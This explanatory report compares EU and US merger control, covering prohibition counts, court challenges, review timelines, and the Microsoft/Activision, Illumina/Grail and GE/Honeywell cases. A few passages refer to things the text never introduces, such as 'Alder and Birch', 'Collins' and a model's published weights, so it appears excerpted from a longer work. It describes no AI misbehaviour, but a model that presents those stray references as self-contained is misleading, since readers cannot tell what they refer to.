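On December 7, 2026, the Commission announced new guidelines for assessing mergers notified from January 1, 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the guidelines pay more attention to innovation and explain in more detail how officials will treat the benefits that firms claim. The guidelines could change which mergers the Commission objects to, but they cannot change its powers or deadlines, which the regulation sets.

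### Why there have been only 33 prohibitions

Between September 21, 1990 and May 31, 2025, firms notified 9,647 deals to the Commission, which prohibited 33 of them, or about one in 290. The last prohibition was in 2023. The Commission prohibited none in 2025, when firms notified 384 deals in all, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. That brought total notifications to about 9,870 by the end of the year. Chambers still counted 33 prohibitions in July 2026.

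The official statistics up to May 2025 show what happened to the other deals:

| Outcome | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without changes | 8,650 | 65 |
| Cleared with commitments | 361 | 151 |
| Withdrawn by the firms | 201 | 56 |
| Prohibited | Not possible | 33 |

Counting bans against all notified deals understates the Commission's power to prohibit mergers, because most of those deals never posed a serious problem. More than 5,300 of the Phase I clearances came through a simplified procedure for mergers that are unlikely to raise concerns. Of the 304 deals that reached Phase II, the Commission cleared only about one in five (65) as the firms had planned them.

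Commitments account for much of the difference. Firms changed their deals to obtain clearance 512 times, more than 15 times the number of bans. They had reason to do so, because the Commission could otherwise prohibit the merger by its own decision. Bans and commitments together affected 545 deals, or 5.6% of those notified. Adding every withdrawal raises the share to 8.3%, but this probably overstates the Commission's influence, since firms also withdraw when their financing fails or when they intend to notify again later.

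Both figures leave out deals that firms dropped during the discussions before notification, or never attempted because their lawyers expected a ban, and nobody can count these reliably. The statistics also cannot show whether the Commission used its influence well. A firm in a hurry may sell a factory to get a harmless merger approved, and the table would record that sale in the same row as a commitment that protected customers from higher prices.

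### Challenging a prohibition

Firms that want to overturn a ban bring an **action for annulment** before the General Court. They have two months and ten days after the Commission notifies them of its decision. They can argue that the Commission broke procedural rules, misread the law or got the substance wrong. The court can change the amount of a fine but cannot rewrite a merger decision, so if a challenge to a ban succeeds, the court annuls the ban. Competitors and customers can also challenge a clearance this way, normally only if they took part in the Commission's investigation.

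The General Court usually takes two to three years to decide a merger case. Its expedited procedure can take less than a year, but the judges tend to allow it only if the case is urgent and depends on a few clear legal issues. A dispute over the Commission's jurisdiction fits that description better than a challenge to a typical ban, which involves market definitions, internal documents and economic models.

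The ban stays in force during the action unless the court suspends it. Even then, Alder and Birch probably could not close, because a suspension would not give them the clearance that Article 7 requires. They would also need the court to lift the freeze.

Even if the firms win in court, they must keep waiting while the Commission re-examines the merger. They must first submit a new notification, update the old one or certify that nothing relevant has changed. A new Phase I of 25 working days then begins, and Phase II can follow. If the Commission still objects, it can prohibit the merger again.

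Few deals can survive a court challenge and the new review that follows. The challenge alone normally takes longer than the 12 to 18 months that Collins gave most American deals. Seven years after the Commission stopped Three's purchase of O2, the Court of Justice sent the dispute back to the General Court, and the judges still had not settled whether the ban was lawful.

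## How long each route takes: the timing data

Two law firms that advise merging companies, Dechert and Akin Gump, track how long contested merger reviews last. Dechert's tracker, DAMITT, covers the United States and the EU. It measures from a deal's announcement to the end of the agency's investigation, so it includes the months of talks before a formal notification.

DAMITT counts only "significant" investigations, which Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) defines differently for the United States and the European Union. A US investigation counts if it ends in a settlement, a lawsuit, an official closing statement, or an abandoned deal for which the agency issues a press release. An EU investigation counts if the Commission accepts commitments in Phase I or opens Phase II.

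Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) covers only American cases but includes more of them than DAMITT. It draws on securities filings and company statements as well as agency announcements, so it includes investigations that the agencies dropped without comment. These are common. The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025 and had published the outcome of only 14 by the time of the report. In the first half of 2026, investigations with a published outcome averaged 9.9 months in both firms' data. The unannounced ones in Akin Gump's data averaged 8.2 months, which brought its overall average down to 9.1. DAMITT's American figures are therefore probably a little high.

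### Time until a freeze takes effect

Speed can mean how soon a freeze takes effect, how soon someone issues a binding decision, or how soon the losing side runs out of appeals. The freeze is immediate in both systems if the firms have to notify their deal, because the law already forbids them to close it. Some deals avoid this automatic freeze. Two of the 18 mergers that the US agencies acted against in fiscal 2025 had never gone through notification, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

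American firms do not always close their mergers as soon as the waiting period allows. The FTC sued on December 2, 2026 to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying its competitor UniFirst. Both companies had certified two months earlier that they had complied with the agency's requests (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). They had presumably agreed to give the FTC more than the statutory 30 days.

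### Time until a binding decision

American investigations that ended in 2025 lasted 12.3 months on average, the longest average in DAMITT's 15-year history, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). The median was 11.6 months. The review of a deal between the aerospace companies Safran and RTX took more than 23 months.

The average then fell to 10.8 months across four investigations in the first quarter of 2026 (Dechert, *DAMITT Q1 2026*, 2026) and to 9.2 months across five in the second (Dechert, *DAMITT Q2 2026*, 2026). Both law firms think that cases inherited from the Biden administration pushed up the 2025 figure. The twelve completed investigations of deals announced in 2025 averaged 9.8 months, which fits that explanation.

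In Europe, Phase II cases averaged 15.5 months in 2025 and 14.1 months in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure covers only two cases, and the 2026 figure covers just one, Universal Music's purchase of the music company Downtown. The Commission issued no Phase II decisions in the second quarter of 2026. In the two 2025 cases, the firms spent an average of 8.4 months in talks before notification and 7.1 months in the formal review. The Commission stopped its statutory clock in both cases.

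The Commission cleared both 2025 deals unconditionally and the 2026 deal with commitments, so the averages show how long it took to approve a difficult merger rather than ban one. The average of 19.35 months for Phase II cases from 2021 to 2024 is probably a better guide to how long a ban takes, because the Commission issued its most recent bans in those years.

An American investigation that ends in a lawsuit has not yet produced a binding decision, so the time in court must be added. Lawsuits filed in 2024 took an average of 203 days from complaint to decision, compared with a ten-year average of 216, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Dechert later revised the 203 to 206. The 2024 average covers only three lawsuits, all filed by the FTC, which lasted between 133 and 289 days. Dechert helped represent Albertsons, one of the companies in the longest case.

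A 12.3-month investigation followed by a 203-day lawsuit takes about 19 months. A European decision, which binds the firms at once, took 15.5 months. By this calculation, the European route is about three and a half months faster.

The sum combines cases that have nothing to do with each other, however. The 12.3 months come from 16 investigations that ended in 2025, only five of them in a lawsuit. The 203 days come from three lawsuits filed the year before, so no deal contributes to both numbers. Comparing the two systems over the same years gives a less consistent picture:

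| Period | US investigation plus lawsuit, in months | EU Phase II, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 11.2 + 7.2 = 18.4 | About 14.5 |
| 2021–2024 | 11.3 + 7.2 = 18.5 | 19.35 |
| 2024 alone | 11.3 + 6.8 = 18.1 | 22.5 |
| 2025 | 12.3 + 6.8 = 19.1 | 15.5 |

For the two longer periods, the American sum uses the ten-year average of 216 days for time in court. Europe was about four months faster in the first period and slightly slower in the second. In 2024 it was more than four months slower, almost entirely because Korean Air's purchase of Asiana Airlines took 39.5 months. Without that case, the European average for the year was 18.2 months, almost the same as the American sum.

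The American total barely changes across the table, while the European total varies by eight months. Each year's ranking therefore depends mostly on which few European cases happened to end that year. A single deal can also differ considerably from the sum. Henkel's purchase of Liquid Nails went from signing to a permanent injunction in 16 months, close to the European average for 2025.

The total time in the United States may change now that the FTC asks federal judges for a final ruling. Since 2015, its lawsuits have taken an average of 190 days to reach a decision, compared with 251 days for the Justice Department, which already sought final rulings. If FTC cases slow to the Justice Department's pace, they will take two months longer, about as much time as the agencies saved in early 2026 by investigating faster.

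### Time until no appeal remains

Neither law firm's figures include the time taken by appeals. Dechert's stop at the Commission's decision in Europe and at the court's decision in the United States. This matters little for American deals, since the losing side seldom appeals, but a challenge to a European ban can add years. A dispute that goes through every appeal is therefore likely to last longer in Europe, even in years when the Commission reaches its decision faster than the American court.

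Dechert's advice to clients reflects the same difference in where the delay falls. In January 2026 it told companies to allow 18 to 24 months for a significant American deal if they wanted to keep the option of fighting in court. For a European deal likely to reach Phase II, it recommended allowing at least 15 months, which covers only the period up to clearance.

### How the investigations ended

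Dechert's reports also show how each significant investigation ended:

| Cases ending in | Settlement or commitments | Deal abandoned | Lawsuit (US) or ban (EU) | No conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| US, 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| US, first half of 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EU, 2024 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EU, 2025 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU, first half of 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

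Firms made concessions in 20 of the 24 European cases but only 18 of the 42 American ones. The threat of a ban could explain the difference, because it makes refusing to bargain riskier in a European case. In an American case, a firm that refuses can hope to win in court, where the agencies won between 50% and 62% of litigated cases under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden.

Dechert's definitions exaggerate the contrast, though. Its data include a European deal cleared in Phase I only if the firms offered commitments, and exclude any deal the firms dropped in Phase I. Firms withdrew seven deals in Phase I in 2024. The table also omits the energy exchange EEX's deal for Nasdaq's power business, which EEX gave up that year on the day the Commission would have opened Phase II.

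The American results also changed sharply between 2024 and 2025, although the agencies' legal powers stayed the same. Officials under Biden disliked settlements, and 62% of significant investigations during his term ended in a lawsuit or an abandoned deal, compared with 25% in Trump's first term. When Trump's appointees returned and again accepted settlements, abandonments fell from nine to one. Officials' willingness to settle seems to affect the outcome at least as much as whether they need a judge to block a deal.

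Much of the bargaining in both systems is not formally recorded, so the true number of concessions is higher than the recorded number by an unknown amount. In fiscal 2025 the Justice Department got four companies to restructure their deals without a formal settlement, an outcome for which DAMITT has no category. Dechert knows of several European deals that the Commission cleared unconditionally after the firms had made private agreements with complainants or other companies.

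American firms can keep bargaining after an agency has sued. Of the five lawsuits filed in 2025, the agencies won two, lost one, settled one and dropped one. The FTC lost its case to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, but GTCR had by then agreed to sell part of its own coatings business. The FTC credits its lawsuit for that sale.

The agencies filed no new merger lawsuits in the first half of 2026, but settlements have not replaced litigation altogether. The FTC sued over UniFirst, and in November it also sued to stop the animal health company Covetrus from buying MWI Veterinary Supply for $3.5 billion.

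Firms that agree to concessions may still have to wait after their deal is cleared. The Commission increasingly requires them to find an approved buyer for the business they have promised to sell before they can close their own deal. Between 2019 and 2025, in cases with this condition, the Commission approved the buyer an average of 5.3 months after clearance in Phase I and eight months after clearance in Phase II. DAMITT's averages leave out this extra time.

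### How much time a power to ban would save

All these averages describe a small and unusual group of mergers, because most deals never reach a disputed ruling by a judge or the Commission. The US agencies issued second requests for only 2.1% of the deals eligible for one in fiscal 2025. Nearly 90% of European cases in 2024 went through a simplified procedure, which took 16.8 working days on average from notification to decision.

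In the disputed cases, much of the time goes into collecting evidence, and an American agency would still need that evidence if it had the power to ban mergers. That power would save at most the seven months or so that a lawsuit takes.

Moving the decision from a judge to an agency would probably save less time than that. FTC cases since 2015 have taken an average of 190 days, 131 of them before the trial began, and a fair administrative procedure would also have to give the firms time to prepare their defense. The European Commission does this during its formal review, which took 7.1 months on average in 2025, slightly longer than the average American merger lawsuit filed that year. The two periods are not equivalent, since the Commission is still investigating during its review, but having an agency decide clearly does not eliminate seven months of work.

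Collecting less evidence can save time under either system. In 2026 the Justice Department began offering merging companies an "expedited consideration" process, in which they first hand over only the material most likely to resolve the case. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue in full. It can still demand everything else, and the law firm Akin Gump doubts that many companies will risk putting off the rest of the work.

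## Deals that faced both kinds of power

The averages compare one group of American mergers with a different group of European ones. Mergers that went through both systems give a closer comparison, because the companies and most of the facts are the same. Microsoft's purchase of Activision, Illumina's purchase of Grail and General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell all went through both, and the authorities disagreed each time.

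### Microsoft and Activision

On January 18, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the Call of Duty video games, for $68.7 billion. The two companies competed in publishing games, but regulators worried mainly about the vertical side of the deal, which would combine a supplier with a distributor of its products. Microsoft makes the Xbox console and runs a cloud gaming service, which streams games from remote servers to a player's device. After the purchase, it might withhold Activision's games from Sony's PlayStation or from competing cloud services.

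The FTC objected first, issuing an in-house complaint on December 8, 2022, after an 11-month investigation. The complaint did not bar the companies from closing the deal, and their promise to wait expired four days later. The European review still kept the deal on hold, which is probably why the FTC did not yet ask a judge for an injunction.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews large mergers separately from the European Commission now that Britain has left the EU. Like the Commission, it can ban a merger itself, and on April 26, 2023, it announced a ban on Microsoft's purchase of Activision. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Activision deal prevented to protect innovation and choice in cloud gaming*, Microsoft had an estimated 60–70% of cloud gaming worldwide, and an independent Activision would have started offering its games through cloud services in the foreseeable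 future. Microsoft had offered to license the games to competing services for ten years. The CMA refused because the offer left out some kinds of service and would have required officials to supervise a fast-changing market for a decade.

Nineteen days later, the European Commission cleared the deal. It shared the CMA's concern about cloud gaming but accepted free ten-year licenses that would let Europeans stream the Activision games they owned on any cloud service. Its press release, *Mergers* (2023), put cloud streaming at only about 1% of the market and noted that no service was streaming Activision's games at the time. Cloud companies had also welcomed the licenses. The CMA replied that such promises would let Microsoft "set the terms and conditions for this market", as Video Games Chronicle's *The European Commission has cleared Microsoft's acquisition of Activision Blizzard* reported.

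Both agencies could ban the merger without going to court, and Microsoft had offered them similar remedies, according to *EU*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird. They reached opposite decisions because they disagreed about whether a ten-year promise would work.

The FTC sued in federal court on June 12, 2023, believing that Microsoft and Activision might close their merger within days. The companies would agree to wait only if the agency sued in Washington, D.C., but it chose northern California, where Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was already hearing a case that Call of Duty players had brought against the merger. She issued a temporary restraining order, heard five days of evidence, and refused the preliminary injunction on July 10 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2023).

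Corley found that Microsoft would probably keep Call of Duty on PlayStation, because much of the game's value came from letting people on different devices play together. The CMA and the European Commission, which both had the power to ban the deal, had also concluded that Microsoft had no financial incentive to withdraw the game. The FTC's defeat on this point, which was its main argument, is therefore weak evidence that judges are too lenient.

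On cloud gaming, however, Corley disagreed with the CMA. She saw no evidence that an independent Activision would have put its games on cloud services. Microsoft had signed contracts with five cloud companies since the FTC's complaint, so she concluded that the merger would increase competition.

Much of the hurry came from the companies' contract, which let either side withdraw after July 18 and might then have left Microsoft owing Activision $3 billion. Axios (2023) reported that the companies had said an injunction would end the deal. Corley warned that the rush had probably left errors in her citations, and she did not address every argument in the FTC's 196-page closing submission. An appeals court refused the FTC emergency relief on July 14, and Corley's restraining order expired that night.

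The British decision still kept the companies from closing the deal, although it had not yet become a final order. The timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / Activision Blizzard merger inquiry* shows that the agency served an interim order on May 5 and made the final order on August 22, six weeks after the American ruling. Even an agency that can ban a merger itself may need several steps to do so, and something has to hold the deal until the ban is final.

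Microsoft had appealed the ban to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist British court, on May 24. The tribunal scheduled the hearing for July 28, three months after the ban, which is much faster than the EU's General Court usually moves. The CMA asked to postpone it to October. The tribunal refused in its *Ruling (Application to Adjourn the Substantive Hearing)* (2023), calling it "in principle wrong, and unfair" to make a decision quickly but review it slowly.

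A week after Corley's ruling, all sides asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to postpone the hearing so that Microsoft and the CMA could talk. They agreed that the American decision was irrelevant to this request. The tribunal's president wanted the CMA to confirm that in evidence because he thought the coincidence in timing "calls for some explanation", according to the tribunal's *Ruling (Second Application to Adjourn the Substantive Hearing)* (2023). Corley's ruling had left the CMA as the only authority still blocking the deal, which very likely affected the negotiations.

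Microsoft proposed a different deal on August 22. Ubisoft, a French game publisher, would acquire the cloud streaming rights to Activision's existing games, and to any it released over the next 15 years, outside the European Economic Area. Microsoft kept the European rights to honor its promises to the Commission. The CMA reviewed this as a new merger and cleared it on October 13, and the companies closed the deal the same day.

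In the CMA's *Microsoft concession a gamechanger that will promote competition*, chief executive Sarah Cardell said no other competition agency had achieved this outcome. She also complained that Microsoft had wasted time and money by insisting on a remedy that the CMA had told the company would not work. Ubisoft's rights also cover the United States, where a judge had let the deal through, so the British ban changed the deal there too.

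The FTC continued its case for another 19 months. On May 7, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Corley's decision. It rejected the FTC's argument that conflicting evidence was enough to entitle the agency to an injunction (*FTC v. Microsoft Corp*, 2025). The FTC had planned to start its in-house trial three weeks after that ruling, but it dropped the case on May 22 (Fortes, 2025, *US FTC dismisses Microsoft-Activision administrative case*). It said only that dismissal best served the public interest.

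### Illumina and Grail

Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines. In September 2020 it agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test to detect many kinds of cancer early. The FTC, which valued the deal at $7.1 billion, argued that Illumina could help Grail by holding back companies developing competing tests, because they had no viable alternative to Illumina's machines.

| Date | United States | European Union |
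|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | FTC votes to sue | Commission agrees to review the deal |
| May–June 2021 | FTC drops its federal court case | Freeze in force |
| August 2021 | Illumina closes the deal; FTC's in-house trial begins | Illumina breaks the freeze |
| September 2022 | FTC's administrative judge rules for Illumina | Commission bans the merger |
| April 2023 | FTC commissioners overrule the judge and order a sale | |
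| July–October 2023 | | Commission fines Illumina, then orders it to give up Grail |
| December 2023 | Appeals court sends the case back; Illumina agrees to divest | |
| June 2024 | Grail becomes independent again | |
| September 2024 | | Court of Justice rules that the Commission had no jurisdiction |

When the FTC voted to sue on March 30, 2021, it believed only a court order could stop the companies from closing the deal. The federal court scheduled an injunction hearing for August 9. Illumina later said both sides had expected a ruling before the temporary restraining order expired on September 20.

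The European Commission became involved through an unusual referral from France. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal was too small for automatic EU review or for review under national merger laws. France used Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a national authority refer a merger to the Commission. Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request, according to France's competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The Commission accepted on April 19, 2021, and European law then barred Illumina from closing the deal.

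On May 20, the FTC (2021) authorized its lawyers to drop the federal case because the European Commission was now investigating. *Illumina, Grail oppose US FTC motion to dismiss case against deal* (Fortes, 2021) reported that the companies, which wanted a quick ruling, accused the agency of "procedural gamesmanship". They warned that the FTC could end the deal by suing again just before their contract expired. *FTC's Illumina-Grail Court Case Dropped Despite Cos.' Protest* (Cole, 2021) reported that the judge let the FTC withdraw the case and left it free to sue again.

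Illumina closed the deal on August 18, while the European Commission was still reviewing it. Illumina had argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and it promised to run Grail as a separate company temporarily. No American order prevented the closing. If the FTC had continued its court case, the restraining order could have lasted another month, and Illumina would have risked contempt of court by ignoring it. A judge might have refused the injunction before then, but by dropping the case the FTC gave up an order it could enforce and relied on the Commission to enforce its own rule.

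The Commission had to respond to a merger that had already closed. On October 29, ten weeks later, it imposed interim measures that required independent managers to run Grail in Grail's own interest and limited the exchange of confidential information. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, close to the legal maximum. The Commission had found that Illumina weighed the risk of a fine against the large fee it would have owed Grail if the deal collapsed.

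Illumina's choice shows that any automatic freeze can fail, because a company may decide that breaking the law costs less than obeying it. The Commission could at least keep Grail separate afterwards and eventually force Illumina to give it up, but nobody could recall a model's published weights.

The decisions on whether the merger was harmful conflicted too. The FTC's administrative law judge ruled for Illumina at the start of September 2022, relying partly on the company's standing offer to supply Grail's competitors on equal terms for 12 years. Days later the European Commission banned the merger. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, called Illumina's proposed remedies "very easy to circumvent", according to BioSpace's *EU Vetoes Illumina's Acquisition of Grail Despite Win in US Court*. In April 2023 the FTC's commissioners overruled their judge and ordered Illumina to sell Grail.

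Illumina appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In December 2023, the court found enough evidence to support the FTC's view that the merger would harm competition. But it also held that the commissioners had judged the supply offer by too strict a standard, so it set aside the order and sent the case back. Two days later, Illumina announced that it would divest Grail. In a statement preserved in Jotup's *Statement Regarding Illumina's Decision to Divest Grail*, the FTC credited the court's decision. By then, a separate European order required Illumina to give up Grail, so the FTC's case was probably only part of the reason.

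Grail became an independent public company in June 2024, 34 months after the deal closed, whereas the government needed 17 years to undo El Paso's pipeline purchase. Illumina had kept Grail partly separate under the Commission's measures, which probably made the two companies easier to split.

Illumina won its jurisdiction case on September 3, 2024, ten weeks after the split. The General Court had sided with the Commission in 2022, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), national authorities that cannot review a merger under their own law may not refer it to the Commission, and the Commission may not encourage or accept such referrals.

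The judgment annulled only the decisions to accept the referrals. Three days later, the Commission withdrew the decisions that had followed, because it had lacked the power to adopt them, according to a notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted. These included the ban, the interim measures, the order to give up Grail and the €432 million fine. Illumina no longer had to pay the fine, but it had already given up control of Grail and kept only a 14.5% stake, according to Illumina (2024).

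The final ruling established that the Commission had no authority to issue its orders, but it did not decide whether the merger would have harmed patients or competitors. By then, the orders had affected Illumina for almost three years. An American agency that needs a court injunction has to defend its jurisdiction before it gets one.

### General Electric and Honeywell

General Electric (GE), a leading maker of large jet engines, agreed in October 2000 to buy Honeywell, which made smaller engines and aircraft electronics, for more than $40 billion. The US Justice Department was mainly concerned about military helicopter engines and the maintenance of certain small engines. On May 2, 2001, it said it would accept the merger if the companies sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and authorized a new firm to service the small engines.

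The European Commission had been reviewing the same deal since February. It feared that GE would sell engines and Honeywell's electronics together at prices that competitors could not match. GE also owned one of the world's largest aircraft leasing companies, which could favor planes fitted with Honeywell equipment. Competitors might then invest less or leave the market, and airlines would eventually pay more. GE offered to sell some businesses, but the Commission found the offer insufficient and banned the merger on July 3, 2001.

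American officials thought that low prices on combined packages would help airlines and accused the Commission of protecting competitors instead of competition. The two authorities also applied different laws. At the time, the Commission had to show that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, while the American test was whether the merger would substantially reduce competition. The Justice Department never asked a judge to stop the revised deal, so we cannot tell from this case how an American court would have treated the Commission's evidence.

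The companies challenged the ban in the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, which ruled in December 2005. The court found serious errors in the Commission's reasoning about combined packages and the leasing business, the most controversial part of the decision. It upheld the ban anyway because the Commission had shown that the merger would reduce competition for certain regional jet engines, business jet engines and small marine turbines.

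By then, more than four years had passed since the deal collapsed, and the companies had long since stopped pursuing it. Because of the delay, the Commission also did not learn until 2005 which of its arguments had failed.

### Comparing the timing

Measured from the day the companies announced each deal, the main decisions came after the following number of months:

| Deal | Ban by a European or British agency | Main American decision | Last court ruling |
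|---|---|---|---|
| GE/Honeywell | 8 | 6 (settlement) | 62 |
| Illumina/Grail | 23 | 30 (FTC order to sell) | 47 |
| Microsoft/Activision | 15 | 18 (judge refuses injunction) | 40 |

In the Microsoft and Illumina cases, the foreign agency's ban came before the main American decision, partly because of the FTC's own choices. The FTC dropped its court case against Illumina, and it waited six months after its in-house complaint before suing Microsoft in federal court. If it had sued Microsoft there in December 2022 and the case had taken 190 days, the average for FTC cases since 2015, a ruling would have come in mid-June 2023, about seven weeks after the British ban. Judge Corley took only 28 days, but the two sides had already collected most of their evidence for the in-house trial.

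Much of the disagreement in these cases would probably have arisen whoever made the decision. All three mergers raised questions about companies at different stages of production or in neighboring markets, where harm is harder to predict than in a merger of direct competitors. The authorities also studied different territories and weighed different remedies. The British and European agencies disagreed about Microsoft's deal even though both could issue bans, and the FTC's commissioners overruled the agency's own judge on Illumina's deal, using the same evidence.

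The authorities also did not act independently of one another. The FTC left it to the European Commission to keep the Illumina deal on hold, so no federal judge ever ruled on an injunction in that case.

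## What courts found when they tested the agencies' decisions

A merger authority can mistakenly block a harmless merger or allow a harmful one, and courts review only some of these mistakes. In Europe, companies whose mergers the Commission has banned bring most of the court challenges, but competitors and customers can also challenge a clearance. Kovacic, Mavroidis and Neven (2014) point out in *Merger control procedures and institutions* that nobody in the United States can appeal an agency's decision to leave a merger alone. Kovacic is the former FTC chairman who criticized the agency's move to federal court.

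The court record bears on an old dispute about whether agencies or courts should decide merger cases. Critics of the European system say that officials who investigate, accuse and decide will defend their first view, and that they would prepare cases more carefully if they had to convince an independent judge. Its defenders say that specialists decide better and faster, and that an agency that has to sue will drop sound cases.

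### The bans that European judges annulled

The EU's courts have annulled six of the Commission's 33 merger bans, though the Court of Justice later reversed one of those six judgments.

| Deal | Ban | Judgment | Months between | Main fault the judges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtours/First Choice | September 1999 | June 2002 | 32 | Too little evidence that the remaining firms would stop competing |
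| WorldCom/Sprint | June 2000 | September 2004 | 51 | The firms had already withdrawn the deal |
| Schneider/Legrand | October 2001 | October 2002 | 12 | Weak analysis outside France, and an objection that Schneider could not properly answer |
| Tetra Laval/Sidel | October 2001 | October 2002 | 12 | Too little evidence of harm across neighboring markets |
| UPS/TNT | January 2013 | March 2017 | 49 | An economic model that UPS never saw in its final form |
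| Three/O2 | May 2016 | May 2020 | 48 | Errors of law and economics (judgment reversed in 2023) |

Airtours sold package holidays in Britain and wanted to buy its competitor First Choice. The merger would have left three large operators with about 83% of the market for short-haul foreign package holidays. The Commission feared that all three would put fewer holidays on sale and let prices rise, without having to agree to do so. It did not argue that any one of them would dominate the market.

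In *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance accepted the Commission's definition of the market but not its prediction that the three big tour operators would hold back supply. The court found that each operator would struggle to see in time whether the others had stopped holding back. It also found that the Commission had underestimated how smaller operators, newcomers, hotel owners and holidaymakers would react if the big three cut supply. The court wrote that the Commission's decision suffered from "a series of errors of assessment" on fundamental points.

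The economist John Kay, in *Mario Monti's parallel universe*, argued that the ban had proved right anyway, because Airtours later fell into desperate trouble while First Choice prospered on its own. That suggests First Choice was better off without Airtours, but it is little evidence of whether three operators would have raised prices together, which was the Commission's reason for the ban.

Schneider and Legrand both made electrical equipment in France. Schneider had already bought 98.7% of Legrand's shares under the exception for public takeovers when the Commission banned the merger and ordered Schneider to sell them. The Commission had treated the markets as national but had judged the companies' strength partly on a European scale. The court found that errors and omissions left the Commission's economic analysis with no value as evidence outside France, according to BBC News (2002).

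The judges agreed that the merger would harm competition in France, but they annulled the ban because it relied on an objection that the Commission had not clearly set out in its statement of objections. Szűcs (2018), in *Judicial Review of the Merger Decisions of the European Commission*, calls this ground decisive.

Three days after the Schneider ruling, the same court annulled the ban on Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel. Tetra Laval made carton packaging and Sidel made equipment for plastic packaging, so the two hardly competed. The Commission mainly worried that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to get ahead in plastic. Szűcs recounts that the judges found the Commission had not proved this, and that they thought the merger's other effects minimal given the company's commitments. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal.

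The WorldCom judgment concerned the Commission's powers rather than its economic analysis. The two American telecoms companies had withdrawn their notification by fax the day before the Commission banned the merger, and the court held that the Commission could not prohibit a merger that no longer existed in the form they had notified.

UPS won on procedure because the Commission changed its econometric model without showing the company the final version. The model applied statistics to past prices to predict how far prices would rise if UPS bought its competitor TNT. The Commission had discussed earlier versions with UPS. According to Oxera's *The General Court's judgment on UPS/TNT* (2017), the final model used one variable to estimate how losing a competitor affects prices and a different one to predict the effect of this merger.

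UPS only had to show that it would have had "even a slight chance" of defending itself better, not that the change had altered the result. The General Court's *Judgment in Case T-194/13 United Parcel Service, Inc. v Commission* (2017) therefore annulled the ban without examining the company's other arguments. It did not decide whether the merger would have harmed customers in the 15 countries the Commission was concerned about.

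The Three/O2 case shows that the reviewing judges can also make mistakes. Computer Weekly reported that the General Court found several errors in the Commission's account of how closely the two mobile networks competed and how far prices would rise. Three years later the Court of Justice held that the General Court had applied the wrong standard of proof. According to Mobile Europe, it also faulted the General Court for distorting parts of the Commission's decision. In June 2026, ten years after the ban, the case was back in court. *EU court explores need to rule on abandoned O2-Three merger in UK* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission argued the deal had been abandoned and concerned a country that had left the EU.

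The six judgments took 34 months on average. The two that took only a year came soon after the Court of First Instance introduced its expedited procedure in February 2001. The court granted that procedure sparingly from the start. It received 12 requests in 2001 and had granted two by the end of the year.

Tetra Laval benefited from a quick ruling because it still owned its Sidel shares when it won. The Commission reviewed the merger again and cleared it with conditions in early 2003. By the time UPS won, its competitor FedEx had bought TNT with the Commission's approval.

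Courts permanently annulled five of the Commission's 33 bans, or about 15%, but the share of banned mergers that were harmless could be lower or higher. Only the Airtours and Tetra Laval judgments rest mainly on a lack of evidence of harm. In the French part of the Schneider case, the judges thought the merger harmful. Other mistaken bans may have gone unchallenged, because a company whose deal has collapsed often has little reason to spend years in court.

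The Commission also wins difficult cases. On September 9, 2026, the General Court upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to block the travel site Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli. The two companies barely competed, but Booking already held 60% to 70% of the market for online hotel agencies. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, explains that the judges considered even a very small increase in that share harmful enough, because it would help keep competition in that market weak. Booking can still appeal.

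### What the companies recovered

Three of the companies that won annulments then sued for compensation. A claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. Schneider and UPS together claimed about €3.4 billion, and the courts awarded €50,000.

Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion. While its case was pending, it had agreed to sell Legrand to a group of investors, with the right to cancel for €180 million if it won in court. It won, but the Commission reopened its review and warned that the merger still threatened competition in France. Schneider let the sale go ahead.

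In 2007 judges awarded Schneider the cost of taking part in the reopened review and two-thirds of a discount it had given the buyers for waiting. The Court of Justice's *The Court sets aside the judgment of the Court of First Instance* (2009) explains that the higher court overturned the award for the discount because Schneider had caused that loss by letting the sale go ahead. The ban had been annulled in time for Schneider to cancel. Cancelling would have risked a €180 million penalty, but that risk came from the sale agreement Schneider had made. The Court of Justice's *European Commission v Schneider Electric SA* (2010) set the remaining award at €50,000, against a claim of about €1.7 billion.

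Airtours, by then called MyTravel, received no damages. The Court of First Instance (2008) held that an error can be serious enough to justify annulling a ban without being the "manifest and grave" kind that creates liability. When assessing liability, judges must allow for the complexity of merger cases and the short deadlines officials work under.

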